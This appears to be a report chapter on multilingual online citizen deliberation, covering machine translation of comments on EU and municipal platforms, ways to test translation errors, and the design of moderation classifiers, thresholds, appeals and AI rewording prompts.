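The largest test of a shared multilingual discussion so far is probably the platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe, where the EU invited people to propose and debate ideas for its future. It ran on Decidim from April 2021 to May 2022. Anyone could post an idea in any of the 24 official EU languages, and others could comment on it or endorse it. Decidim's *The Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022) explains that people translated the official information, while software translated what participants wrote. This split is sensible because a mistake in a fact sheet misleads every reader of that language, and the organisers can prepare fact sheets in advance.

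Kantar Public's official final report, *Multilingual Digital Platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022), lists 18,955 ideas and 22,570 comments. Translating all of them in advance into the platform's other 23 languages would have taken about 955,000 translations, most of which nobody would have opened. A platform of this size does better to translate a comment when someone first opens it in a given language, then store the translation for later readers.

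Rosa, in *Report on harnessing innovation on online deliberation*, reports over 5 million unique visitors and more than 53,000 active participants. Kantar Public counted only 41,525 ideas and comments in total, so many of the 53,000 must have done something other than write, such as endorsing an idea. Rosa calls multilingualism a significant factor in the platform's success. He works for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and helped select and set up the platform, so he knows it well but isn't a neutral judge.

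Participation varied widely between countries. Hungary produced 279 contributions per million inhabitants and Poland only 26, although both had the same translation service. Publicity and national politics probably explain more of this gap than language does. Translation didn't bring in a cross-section of the population either. About 73% of contributors who stated their gender were men, and about 71% of those who stated their education had studied to the age of 20 or beyond. More than a third didn't state their gender and even more didn't state their education, so the true shares could be quite different. The abstract of the Joint Research Centre's *Harnessing innovation on online deliberation* concludes that multilingualism is essential for engaging citizens across Europe, but also that "how inclusive inclusiveness is, needs to be ascertained".

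### Whether people reply across languages

Barriere and colleagues collected more than 20,000 comments on about 4,200 of the Conference platform's proposals. In more than 40% of proposal-comment pairs, the comment was in a different language from the proposal. Some 46% of threads contained more than one language, and 684 debates contained three or more. People also disagreed across languages. In one published example, someone objects in Polish to a Spanish proposal about national sovereignty.

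Whether 40% is a lot depends on what would happen if people ignored language. The chance that two random texts are in different languages is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of all the languages. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of texts were in English, 20% in German, 15% in French and 5% in each of five other languages. The squares add up to 0.235, so about 77% of comments would be in a different language from the proposal. On these assumptions, Europeans often crossed languages but still preferred their own.

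The figure may also overstate or understate what translation achieved, because the language of a comment doesn't show how its author read the proposal. A Dutch reader who knows French may have answered a French proposal in Dutch without needing a translation. A Finn who read a Greek proposal in Finnish translation and replied in Greek using separate software would count as staying within one language. Platforms could record whether a translation was on the screen when someone clicked "reply".

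Kantar Public counted about 19,000 ideas, more than four times the number of proposals in the dataset, so most ideas probably drew no comments in any language. Discussion was also concentrated, with about 60% of the comments in the 382 debates (9% of the total) that had ten or more comments. Translation makes cross-border replies possible, but it can't make people interested in so many separate ideas.

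*Multilingual Deliberative Democracy*, an article in the Luxembourg magazine *forum*, reviews two earlier face-to-face experiments with similar results. Tomorrow's Europe brought together 362 randomly selected citizens for a weekend. In Europolis, small groups speaking two or three languages talked with the help of a moderator. The researchers concluded that people can debate across languages when they have translation. Both events had human support, so they show that citizens are able and willing to do this, but they don't show whether translation software is good enough.

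### IDEAL's pilots

The EU is now funding attempts to improve on the Conference platform. CORDIS's *Fostering multilingual citizen deliberation in Europe* describes IDEAL, a project that is extending Decidim with translation, subtitles, text simplification, a tool that reads text aloud and a chatbot. Simplification can help because a faithful translation of a planning document may be as hard to read as the original, but shortening the text may also remove important details.

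IDEAL has 12 partner organisations, a budget of €2.9 million, and 36 months to run three pilots. On 19 September 2026, the Greek organisation IASIS held a session in Thessaloniki where 34 participants, including people with visual impairments and their caregivers, tested the project's mobile app and commented on it. Participants in a session like this can find a confusing menu or an unreadable subtitle, but the session is far too small to establish whether translation changes who speaks or what a group decides.

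Another EU experiment, MultiPoD, invited people from several countries to an online assembly on housing and aimed to translate "cultural meanings" as well as words. This could mean adding a note that explains what a housing cooperative is, which would be harmless. It could also mean rewriting a blunt comment to suit another country's idea of politeness, and the reader would then no longer be reading what the writer said.

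### A room for each language

The alternative is to let each language group discuss the question separately. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform did this at its largest event, in December 2022. The 7,863 participants used 19 languages in 890 rooms. Gelauff and colleagues explain that each agenda has one language, and that the software randomly assigns people to identical rooms for the same language and time slot. Rooms averaged about 11 people, calculated by dividing the total hours participants spent in rooms by the rooms' scheduled hours.

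This design needs far less translation, and people can check almost all of it beforehand. The organisers need the agenda, the arguments for and against, and the spoken instructions in each language. They also need up to 20 versions of the private messages that encourage quiet participants, and a separate list of words that trigger an alert. During the discussion, participants hear each other's own words, jokes and tone of voice, and nobody has to wait for subtitles.

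People in separate language rooms never hear an objection that occurs only to speakers of another language. This mattered less for the Stanford event, because its aim was to learn what people in many countries thought about bullying in virtual worlds after discussing it. In the German city, it would defeat much of the purpose. A Turkish-language room would let Leyla and other shopkeepers speak fluently, but Jonas wouldn't be in it, and the cyclists in the German room could go on believing that nobody drives to the bakery.

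Separate rooms also need enough people. A live group of at least eight requires eight speakers of the same language who are free at the same time. If a city had only five Tigrinya speakers among its participants, for example, it would have to leave them in a room that is too small or put them in a German-speaking one without help. A shared discussion with translation can include even a single speaker of a language, if the software handles that language well.

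Organisers can combine the two designs, and the political scientist Laurie Boussaguet recommends alternating between phases in one language and phases in several. In Esch, participants at each table worked in their own language, and the tool translated their transcripts and results for the rest of the assembly. DemocracyNext's *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* reports that the organisers had translated everything from the website to the 10,000 invitation letters into five languages, and that they provided live interpretation into Arabic and Turkish. The Stanford platform's procedure would also suit a combination, because each room typically finishes by choosing two questions for a panel of experts, few enough for a person to check the translations.

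For Leyla's city, the best order is probably a short discussion in each language followed by a longer one together. People who are nervous about speaking up could try out their arguments in the short one. The city would have to keep each group from settling on a position before meeting anyone who disagrees.

### Respect and persuasion

Translation can change a remark's tone even when it gets the facts right. In the EU's citizens' panel, the interpreters' neutral voices partly covered the speakers' anger, sadness and irony. The observer calls this "flattening", but thinks it may have helped by making it harder for forceful speakers to dominate. Kalampokis and colleagues cite research in which interpreters tended to simplify and neutralise language, which may reduce conflict.

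The slower pace of interpreted meetings may also make them more inclusive. The sociologist Nicole Doerr studied the European Social Forum, a series of meetings held between 2002 and 2010 by activists from many countries. A majority of the participants she studied found these multilingual meetings more inclusive and transparent than their national ones. Interpretation made the meetings longer, and the organisers needed stricter rules about who could speak and when, which gave quieter people a turn. CORDIS's *Multilingual democracy found in translation* similarly reports, from a comparison of forums and social movements, that linguistic differences can lead to more inclusive decisions.

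It is doubtful whether this benefit carries over to software. It seems to have come largely from the slow pace and formal rules, which instant written translation lacks. Organisers who want these effects can get them without translation, for example by limiting each person's speaking time. Activists who travel to an international forum are also unusually motivated to listen to foreigners.

The effect on persuasion is even less certain. A plain factual claim, such as Leyla's about her customers, should survive translation better than an argument that depends on a proverb or sarcasm. That would favour people who argue in a dry, formal style. But readers might also discount any comment they know a machine translated, however good the argument.

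A platform could separate these effects by showing Leyla's comment to three groups of German readers and asking how respectful and convincing they found it. The first group would read a machine translation and the second a professional translator's version, both with the same label, so any difference beyond chance would come from the wording. The third group would read the machine translation without the label and be told afterwards that it was machine-translated. Comparing their answers with the first group's would measure the effect of the label.

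### How translations go wrong

The quality of machine translation depends heavily on how much text in a language was available for training. Behrendt and colleagues consider automatic translation "fairly reliable" by now and note that research has moved mostly to low-resource languages, for which little text exists, with a language model for Luxembourgish as one example. Kalampokis and colleagues warned in 2024 that translation was weaker for minority languages and dialects, whose vocabulary may differ from the standard. A system that translates official Arabic well can therefore mistranslate a comment written in the Arabic that people use at home.

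General descriptions of translation quality are of little help to organisers. The European Committee of the Regions calls eTranslation one of the most accurate systems on the market but warns that accuracy varies with the type of text and the pair of languages. An average across languages doesn't show a city how accurate the system is for the language pairs it needs. Good results on news articles or laws also don't guarantee good results on hurried comments full of spelling mistakes.

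Translation can change a comment's tone. It can make an angry comment sound mild, so that other participants underestimate how strongly the writer feels, or make a normal request sound like a command. Irony is riskier because losing it can reverse the meaning. If someone who hates the street plan writes "Well done, city hall", a translation that loses the irony reads as praise, and the planning department may count the comment as support.

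Translation can change the meaning of a political term without anyone noticing. "Equality" and "emancipation" both sound plausible in a proposal about rights, so a reader has no reason to suspect that one has replaced the other. People can also misunderstand each other even when the translation is correct. In the EU panel, Swedish and Romanian members misunderstood each other about the welfare state because they had grown up with very different ones. A glossary can't fix that, but a facilitator can ask each side what the state would pay for.

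LLMs also make mistakes that are harder to spot. They may add a reason the writer never gave, leave out an awkward sentence, or answer a question in the comment instead of translating it. The result usually reads smoothly, whereas older systems often produced broken sentences when they failed, so readers could tell something was wrong. Speech recognition can also produce words that nobody said, especially when there is background noise. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the length, numbers and names in the two versions, but these checks won't detect a missing "not".

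Some developers want translation systems to make more changes to what people say. Kalampokis and colleagues propose translation that condenses speech, as an interpreter does, and adapts to the situation, including how polarised the discussion is. This might help in a tense live meeting, but in writing it would amount to softening people's words without their consent.

### Testing translation with bilingual residents

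A city can measure most of these errors before it opens the platform. Suppose the German city expects comments in Polish, Turkish and Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. It collects 200 comments in each language, from earlier consultations or from volunteers, and translates them into German with the system it plans to use. The sample should look like real comments, with slang, spelling mistakes and some irony. If the city adds extra difficult comments, it should report their results separately, because they would inflate the overall error rate.

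Comments in different languages may also differ in difficulty. To allow for this, the city can have professional translators write the same 50 comments in all three languages and include them in the samples. If Kurmanji also does worse on these, the software is a more likely cause than the subject matter.

Two bilingual residents then compare each original with its translation, and a third decides when they disagree. They count a serious error if the translation would mislead a reader about what the writer wants or why, contains a claim the writer didn't make, or makes a polite writer sound insulting. Small grammatical mistakes don't count. Some disagreement is normal even without translation. When Barriere and colleagues had people judge whether Conference comments supported or opposed a proposal, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

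The city needs to rate tone separately. One group rates from 1 to 5 how polite and how angry the original comments are, and another group rates the translations without seeing the originals. The city should look at the change in each comment's ratings as well as the average change, because if half the comments become ruder and half become milder, the average hardly changes even though nearly every writer has been misrepresented.

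These invented results show how to read the error counts:

| Language of the original | Comments with a serious error | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Turkish | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Kurmanji | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

The range expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing only 200 comments. It uses the Wilson method, which suits small percentages better than the usual plus-or-minus formula. To compare two languages, the city should calculate the margin of error for the difference between them, which is roughly

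1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of comments. Turkish is 3 percentage points worse than Polish, with a margin of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Kurmanji is 9 points worse than Turkish, with a margin of about 6, so the system almost certainly treats Kurmanji speakers worse.

The test doesn't prove that the Polish and Turkish translations are equally good. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between serious error rates of 3% and 6%, the city would need about 750 comments in each language. Very small tests are especially misleading because a supplier could translate 50 comments without a serious error and still have a true rate as high as 6%.

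The city should decide in advance what it will do with the results. If it sets a limit of 5%, Kurmanji clearly exceeds it, and a bilingual person should check every Kurmanji comment before it appears. Turkish is borderline because its range includes the limit. The city could test more Turkish comments or ask bilingual readers to check those that attract many replies. Polish's measured rate is within the limit, though its range extends slightly above it.

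The same test has to run from German into Turkish, because a system that translates well into German may still translate poorly into Turkish, and Leyla depends on the Turkish translation for everything she reads. Both tests have to be repeated whenever the supplier changes the model. Another reason the city needs to know the error rates is that classifiers may later work on the translated text.

### Wider participation or a dominant language

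Translation includes people who would be shut out of a discussion held in one language. About 40% of Europeans believe they can hold a conversation in English, and people with more education and higher professional positions are more likely to be able to. An English-only discussion would therefore favor people who already have more influence. A city that works only in German similarly disadvantages recent immigrants, even if unintentionally.

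People don't always recognise that dropping translation would exclude some participants, even when they would be among those excluded. In a focus group after one of EUCOMMEET's automatically translated discussions, a woman from a rural area suggested that it would have gone more smoothly in English. When the interviewer asked about her own English, she admitted that she couldn't have followed the discussion. If organisers ask participants whether they want translation, some will put a smooth meeting before their own chance to take part.

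A dominant language can also regain its influence in parts of the process that translation doesn't cover. The observer in the EU panel saw members form groups by language during coffee breaks, when no interpreters were available, and a 77-year-old Hungarian was cut off from his group when his equipment failed. When members were writing their proposals, one facilitator told them that "if it's good in English, then it should be satisfactory". Although members could speak any of 24 languages in the debate, another researcher, Alvaro Oleart, found that the Conference's final recommendations existed first in English and that the drafting favoured people who were comfortable with it.

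Language is only one barrier to participation. In *Civic technologies are on the rise. But is everyone being heard?* (2026), Gavrilut of the IDEAL project argues that "access is not the same as voice". Two people using the same translated platform may differ in whether they feel entitled to contradict an official, or know what will happen to their comments. Verhasselt, whose doctoral dissertation examines language in citizens' assemblies, likewise considers that language affects the quality of participation and the perceived legitimacy of the process, as well as who can take part.

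The Conference figures can't show whether translation widened participation, because there was no comparable platform without it. A city can get a better answer by introducing translation in some neighbourhoods' consultations before others, choosing the order at random, and comparing who takes part. It should also track what happens to contributions in each language. If Turkish comments make up 10% of the total but receive only 3% of the replies (invented figures), the city should check how well the software translates them and how far down the page they appear. Before anyone adopts the final recommendations, bilingual participants should compare the German and Turkish versions and have the right to change either.

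## Moderating contributions: scores, thresholds and human review

Leyla's comment has to pass moderation before Jonas can answer it. The organiser has to decide which comments are doubtful enough for a person to check and what happens to them until someone reviews them.

### From written rules to appeals

Moderation starts with rules that participants can read before they write. Writers and moderators can apply a specific rule, such as "criticise the proposal, not the person who made it", more easily than "be respectful". Showing people the rules as they join a community also helps. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, cite an earlier study on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, where a single screen of guidelines for new members reduced the number of comments reported for review.

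The software then scores each contribution. The score's meaning depends on what the developers trained the classifier to predict. Perspective, a free tool that Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017, predicts toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Nextdoor built a model that predicts whether its community moderators would vote to remove a comment. Behrendt and colleagues describe another approach, which predicts whether a comment needs a moderator to step in. None of these predictions matches a city's own rules exactly. For example, a polite comment that gives a neighbour's home address breaks any sensible privacy rule but will probably get a low toxicity score.

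Next, the organiser sets the threshold score for acting on a comment. The share of comments scoring 0.8 that break the rules depends on the debate and on the rules, so it need not be 80%. The organiser therefore has to test thresholds on comments its own staff have labelled.

The mildest action is to ask the author to reconsider before posting. The platform can also flag the comment to a moderator, hide it from readers unless they ask to see it, delete it, or suspend the author. Some systems take different actions at different scores. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook handled comments that might incite violence. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and sent the author a warning.

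Finally, authors need a way to appeal, whether or not the law gives them a right to one. Someone other than the first moderator should hear the appeal and read both the comment in its original language and the comments it answers. The decision should also be quick, because a comment restored after ten days has missed nearly half of a three-week consultation. The platform can partly make up for the delay by giving the restored comment a new date, so that it appears among the latest ones.

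### Checking before or after publication

A platform that checks every comment before publication spares readers all the abuse that its moderators recognise. But comments then appear only as fast as staff can review them. If Jonas replies to Leyla on Friday evening and nobody approves his reply until Monday, she may have stopped checking the discussion.

Checking contributions after publication keeps the conversation moving, but it exposes people to abuse until someone acts. Two trials on Nextdoor suggest how much this delay matters. In the first, the platform could filter a comment only after a member had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The trials also differed in other ways, including the classifier, but Grüning and Katsaros think slow reporting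 is the most likely reason for the small reduction in the first trial.

Most written consultations can combine the two approaches by holding only the highest-scoring comments for a person to check. This works only if someone is available to check them, including in the evenings and at weekends, when many residents have time to write.

Heavy moderation can also make people trust the process less. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports an experiment in Singapore that compared platforms with low and high moderation. Participants on the low-moderation platforms considered the policy more legitimate and their discussion partners' claims more valid. The result may not hold in other countries, but a city that moderates a debate about its own plan should expect some suspicion. It can reduce that suspicion by publishing how many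 comments it removed and under which rules.

### Stanford: a score, a poll and a supervisor

In the Stanford platform's live video rooms, moderation can begin only after someone has spoken. Gelauff and colleagues describe how software transcribes the speech, gives the transcript a toxicity score and checks it against a list of words for that language. If the score is above the threshold or a listed word appears, the system reports possible abuse. Participants can also report each other for being abusive or off-topic, for technical problems, or for some other reason.

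When someone is reported for abuse or straying off-topic, the platform polls everyone in the room except that person and anyone who reported them. It then passes the result to a human supervisor, who can read the transcript or enter the room unseen. The supervisor may do nothing, send the speaker a private message, stop them from speaking for a while, or block them permanently.

The poll gives the supervisor information that a transcript lacks. People who were in the room know whether a remark was a joke between two participants who had been teasing each other, and whether the speech recognition turned a harmless word into an insult. But a room of ten leaves only eight or nine voters, and most of them may object more to the speaker's opinion than to how the speaker behaved. Supervisors should therefore treat the vote as evidence about what happened and apply the written rules themselves.

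The system also depends on its flags because a few administrators usually supervise all the rooms and can't listen to everything. They are likely to miss abuse that neither the software nor a participant flags.

### KOSMO: flagging good comments too

KOSMO is a moderation assistant for written discussions on adhocracy+. Its developers are Liquid Democracy, the German Institute for Participatory Design and Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf. Like most such tools, KOSMO flags uncivil comments to moderators, but it also flags engaging ones that deserve more attention. Marie-Kathrin Siemer of Liquid Democracy told Democracy Technologies that a discussion without bad comments isn't necessarily a good one. Marc Ziegele, one of the developers in Düsseldorf, added that good contributions often get lost among the many others.

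The team chose four criteria for a good comment: rationality, reciprocity, civility and constructiveness. It implemented rationality and civility first. A comment counts as rational if it offers a clear argument, additional knowledge or a coherent proposal, so Leyla's information about her customers should qualify. The developers labelled over 20,000 comments by hand to train the classifiers, and the two criteria took them two and a half years. Ziegele called the results "good, but far from perfect".

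Flagging good comments changes the moderator's job. Moderators who see only the worst comments spend the day reading insults. Ziegele hoped KOSMO would make their work less exhausting and more constructive. A moderator who sees Leyla's comment in the queue could thank her and ask how many customers come by car. This is closer to facilitation than moderation, and it gives the moderator influence over the debate. If moderators mostly highlight comments that support the city's plan, readers will get a false picture of what residents think. Moderators should therefore record which comments they highlight on each side.

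### The end of Perspective

For years, many platforms got their toxicity scores from Perspective, a Jigsaw service. Coral, a commenting system that more than 100 newsrooms used in 2022, relied on it to catch comments that might break the rules. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

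Stanford's developers replaced Perspective in May 2026 with a scoring service they host themselves. Other platforms have moved to LLMs. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a respondent says that customers now use a feature called "Triage by Persona", which can do everything the Perspective plug-in did and can be adapted to each community. Another user had found one LLM, Gemini Flash 2.0, inadequate for their community and was advised to try a newer version.

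A city that hosts its own classifier decides when the model changes and doesn't have to send residents' comments to an outside company, but it needs staff who can maintain the software. An LLM from a supplier is easier to set up, but the supplier may alter or withdraw the model. Long before Perspective's shutdown, Jigsaw retrained the model without telling users, and their results shifted.

Thresholds don't carry over from one tool to another. A comment that Perspective scored at 0.7 might get 0.4 or 0.9 from its replacement (both figures are invented), even if the two tools are equally good at ranking comments from mild to abusive. Before switching, the city should run its labelled comments through the new tool and use the scores to choose a new threshold.

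### How many comments a threshold flags

In a hypothetical example, residents write 10,000 comments, and 300 of them are abusive. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones (the false positive rate).

The classifier therefore flags 270 of the 300 abusive comments (90%) and 485 of the 9,700 acceptable ones (5%), 755 in total. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are abusive, is 270 ÷ 755, or about 36%. Nearly two in three flags are false alarms, even though the classifier correctly passes 95% of acceptable comments, because acceptable comments far outnumber abusive ones.

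In general,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of comments that are abusive, r is the share of abusive comments that the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. If only 50 of the 10,000 comments were abusive, as might happen in a mini-public whose members know each other, the same classifier would have a precision of about 8%. A supplier who advertises high precision may have measured it on a collection of texts in which abuse was common.

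The city can choose a stricter threshold, so that the platform flags only comments with higher scores. This produces fewer false alarms but misses more abuse. A lower threshold has the opposite effect. The table continues the invented example:

| Threshold | Abusive comments caught | Acceptable comments flagged | Total to review | Precision | Abusive comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 97%, false positive rate 12%) | 291 | 1,164 | 1,455 | 20% | 9 |
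| Middle (catches 90%, false positive rate 5%) | 270 | 485 | 755 | 36% | 30 |
| Strict (catches 70%, false positive rate 1%) | 210 | 97 | 307 | 68% | 90 |

At one minute per comment, moderators would need about 24 hours at the low threshold, 13 at the middle one and 5 at the strict one. To choose, the city can calculate how many more comments moderators must read to find one more abusive comment. Going from the strict threshold to the middle one means reading 448 more comments to find 60 more abusive ones, or about 7 for each. Going from the middle threshold to the low one means reading 700 more to find 21, or about 33 for each. Many cities would accept the extra reading at the middle threshold but not at the low one.

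The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged comment. A false alarm takes a minute of staff time if a moderator reads the comment while it stays online, but it silences someone if the platform hides the comment automatically. At the middle threshold, automatic hiding would remove 485 acceptable comments from view. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average, and the rate may be much higher for people who write in dialect or whose comments the software has translated.

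The city could use two of these thresholds together. The platform would hold the 307 comments above the strict threshold until a moderator had read them. It would publish the other 448 flagged comments immediately and queue them for review. Only 97 acceptable comments would have to wait, compared with 485 if the platform held everything above the middle threshold. However, 60 abusive comments would stay visible until a moderator reviewed them.

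Missed abuse is harder to count than false alarms, because nobody reviews comments that the software didn't flag. At the middle threshold, 9,245 comments go unflagged and 30 of them are abusive, so a random sample of 500 would contain one or two abusive comments. The city will learn more by checking mainly the comments that scored just below the threshold and those that participants reported, plus a smaller random sample of the rest.

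### Deleting comments and hiding them

A moderation system also affects what people write next. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied this effect in 412 million public comments that American adults posted on Facebook in English between June and August 2022. They couldn't randomly decide which violent comments to leave online, so they compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but Facebook usually acted only on comments above the threshold, so a sharp difference in commenters' later behaviour at that point is probably an effect of the action.

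Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, even among people other than its author. In longer threads, the researchers found no significant effect. After Facebook deleted a person's comment, that person posted less for a while and then gradually returned to their usual rate, but continued to break the rules less often. Hiding a comment had small effects that were not statistically significant.

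The Nextdoor trials, each with 100,000 users, support the finding about hiding. Grüning and Katsaros randomly assigned half the users in each trial to a version that filtered offensive content. Even when this removed almost all views of offensive posts, people visited, read and wrote about as much as before, and they wrote as many offensive posts and comments. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects. But users saw little offensive content even without the filter. In the first trial, those without it viewed an average of about 360 comments in the month after joining the trial, and others had reported only two or three of these as hurtful or harmful. A filter might have more effect in a debate where insults are common.

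Facebook told people when it deleted their comments, and it suspended some of them for a day, but it hid comments without notice. The warning may explain why deletion appeared to improve people's later behavior and hiding did not. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which explaining a removal also reduced later violations. The Facebook results apply only to comments near the thresholds, and one of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.

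Hiding a comment still protects readers, which may be all an organiser wants. But a public body shouldn't hide comments secretly. If the city hid Leyla's comment without telling her, she would keep believing her neighbours could read it, and she couldn't appeal. Whatever action the platform takes, it should tell the author which rule the comment broke and how to contest the decision.

### Asking the author to reconsider

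A platform can avoid some of these problems by intervening before the author posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite a large randomised trial on Twitter, led by Katsaros, in which the software asked people to reconsider replies that looked offensive. Fewer people sent such replies, and those who had seen the prompt also posted fewer offensive tweets later. Few other moderation tools have evidence of an effect beyond the comment in question. The prompt is also cheap to run and leaves the decision to the author, so a false alarm causes only a few seconds' delay and some irritation.

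LLMs can go further and suggest new wording. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, pairs of people discussed gun control while an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM, offered them rephrased versions of their messages. Behrendt and colleagues report that this improved the quality of the conversations and made people feel better understood. Both results are good reasons to try rewording, but a private chat between two strangers differs from a public debate that the planning department also reads.

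More recent designs deal more fully with what happens when the author declines. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system for programmers' forums that first explains what is offensive about a comment, then offers several milder versions alongside the original. The author may keep the original, because requiring a change would infringe their freedom of speech. But the system then informs the moderators, and the forum may hide the comment from public view by default.

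Sending a comment to moderators after its writer refuses a suggested rewording is acceptable if they would have checked it anyway because of its score. It would be unfair to treat the refusal as a sign of bad intent, because the suggestion may be worse than the original. Suppose Leyla writes, "Whoever drew this plan has never had to sell a loaf of bread," and the software proposes, "I am concerned that the plan may not fully consider small businesses." The new version is more polite, but it drops her anger and her point that the planners lack experience.

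*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) lists similar risks, including software that misreads tone and standards of civility that favour one culture. It also describes a privacy problem, because the software has to read drafts that people may decide not to send, and proposes running the check on the user's device.

A larger risk arises when thousands of people accept suggestions from the same model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tests what happens when LLMs draft or polish political posts under instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. As the title indicates, this help can steer the opinion of a whole group. If a model makes every objection to the street plan slightly milder, individual authors may not notice, but the planning department will underestimate the opposition.

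Enríquez and colleagues recommend that AI flag offensive language and suggest other phrasings without suppressing real disagreement. The safest way is to underline the offending words, name the rule and let the author rewrite the sentence. An AI suggestion could appear only when the author asks for one, for example when writing in a second language. The platform should also record which suggestions people accept, so that researchers can check whether the suggestions shift opinions in one direction.

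### Automated and human-moderated rooms in Finland and Nepal

The best evidence on whether live group discussions need a human moderator comes from the randomised Finnish trial held in November 2023. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024) report in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* that 237 people used the Stanford platform without a human moderator, 234 talked on Zoom with one, and 200 met in a Helsinki hotel with one. All discussed the same citizens' initiatives in groups of about ten, with the same briefing material. The same trained moderators worked on Zoom and at the hotel.

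Besides the similar shifts in opinion, Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* found that participants learned about the topics in all three settings, with only slight differences between them. After the event, 95% of those at the hotel were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% on Zoom and 83% on the Stanford platform. The share who were very satisfied was 70% at the hotel, 46% on Zoom and 39% on the Stanford platform, so most of the drop came from moving online and less from giving up the human moderator. People in the automated rooms also tended to rate the quality of their discussions lowest, although ratings were high in all three settings.

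The trial can't show how much of the gap between the two online settings is due to the missing moderator. The Stanford platform also has its own speaking queue, time limits and screen layout, and some people may have preferred Zoom. A cleaner test would put human moderators in half the Stanford rooms and leave everything else the same.

It also provides little evidence about handling abuse. The human moderators were told to step in when the conversation stalled, when someone dominated or stayed silent, or when someone was disrespectful, so their job was mostly facilitation. Participants gave an average rating of 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether others had respected them and their views. They had agreed to spend a weekend discussing drug policy under their own names for €200, and the moderators had few insults to deal with. An open debate among anonymous strangers would be a much harder test.

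In Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Herne calls the results particularly promising because automated discussions are considerably less expensive. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, helped to organise and pay for the event. Automation saves money because 24 rooms of ten people would otherwise need 24 moderators. An organiser has to weigh that saving against satisfaction that was ten percentage points lower, which could affect whether people come back or recommend the process to others.

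Reul and colleagues ran a second randomised trial in Nepal in May 2025, comparing discussions of agricultural policy on the Stanford platform with in-person ones. The 268 participants on the platform took part in a single 90-minute, audio-only session. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held despite greater technical difficulties. Gelauff leads the platform's development and co-wrote the Nepalese study, so a replication by people without a stake in the software would be valuable.

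The Nepalese rooms had even less automated help than the researchers intended. Between February 2025 and February 2026, a fault stopped the platform from displaying its private messages to quiet participants, although it recorded them as shown. If the findings held anyway, a structured agenda and an orderly queue may account for much of the effect that people credit to moderation.

### Excluding people or letting them make amends

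*Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analyses 32 interviews with Reddit moderators to examine how they think about dealing with people who keep breaking the rules. Together, the moderators looked after 123 subreddits, the site's separate discussion communities.

The moderators largely shared deliberative theorists' belief in civility and rationality, but not their belief in equality. They gave priority to excluding people who act in "bad faith", even though this denies those people an equal right to take part. They used the term to mean repeatedly refusing to put things right after breaking a rule. People willing to put things right could stay, perhaps after a warning or a temporary ban.

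Heitmayer calls this process norm repair, borrowing from the study of conversation, where "repair" describes how speakers deal with misunderstandings and slips. Deliberative theory sets out how people ought to talk, but people frequently break its rules even in discussions with good results. On this account, a good discussion needs people who mostly follow the rules and a reliable way to recover when someone doesn't.

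The strongest argument for exclusion is that it protects other people's equality. If one man insults every woman who comments, and women stop commenting, letting him stay silences more people than removing him would. But moderators can't see motives, and someone who is clumsy with words, angry for good reason, or badly translated may look like a troublemaker. Defining bad faith by what people do after a warning, as the moderators did, is therefore sensible because a reviewer can check that.

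The interviews show how moderators see their own decisions, and the people they banned might describe those decisions differently. Reddit also differs from a public consultation because a banned user can usually join another community, while a resident has only one city council. The city therefore has more reason to let people make amends after breaking a rule. But subreddit moderators can wait months for someone to improve, whereas a three-week consultation leaves little time for second chances.

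The German city could respond to a first insult by holding the comment, naming the rule it breaks and inviting the author to rephrase it. After a second, it could do the same and suspend the author's right to post for a day. It should exclude the author from the discussion only if the insults continue after that, and a human should make that decision, which the author can appeal. Moderators should remove threats and published private details immediately, because rephrasing them doesn't undo the harm. Residents who lose the right to post should still be able to send the planning department their opinions by letter or email, because they should keep a say in what happens to the street.

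## Ranking and removal: who gets seen

Fewer people see Leyla's comment if a moderator removes it, if it waits in a review queue, if the platform ranks it low, or if it is missing from a list of highlights. Leyla will probably notice a removal. She may not notice the other three, because she can still find her own comment. She could easily conclude that it didn't interest anyone.

These losses also add up when a platform sorts comments by popularity. A comment that moderators held from Friday to Monday starts with no votes, below comments that collected votes all weekend, and it gains few because few people scroll down to it. A toxicity score can also reduce a comment's visibility without any removal. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) lists temporary holds and not recommending the content to anyone among the ways platforms respond to such scores.

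### Dialects and identity terms

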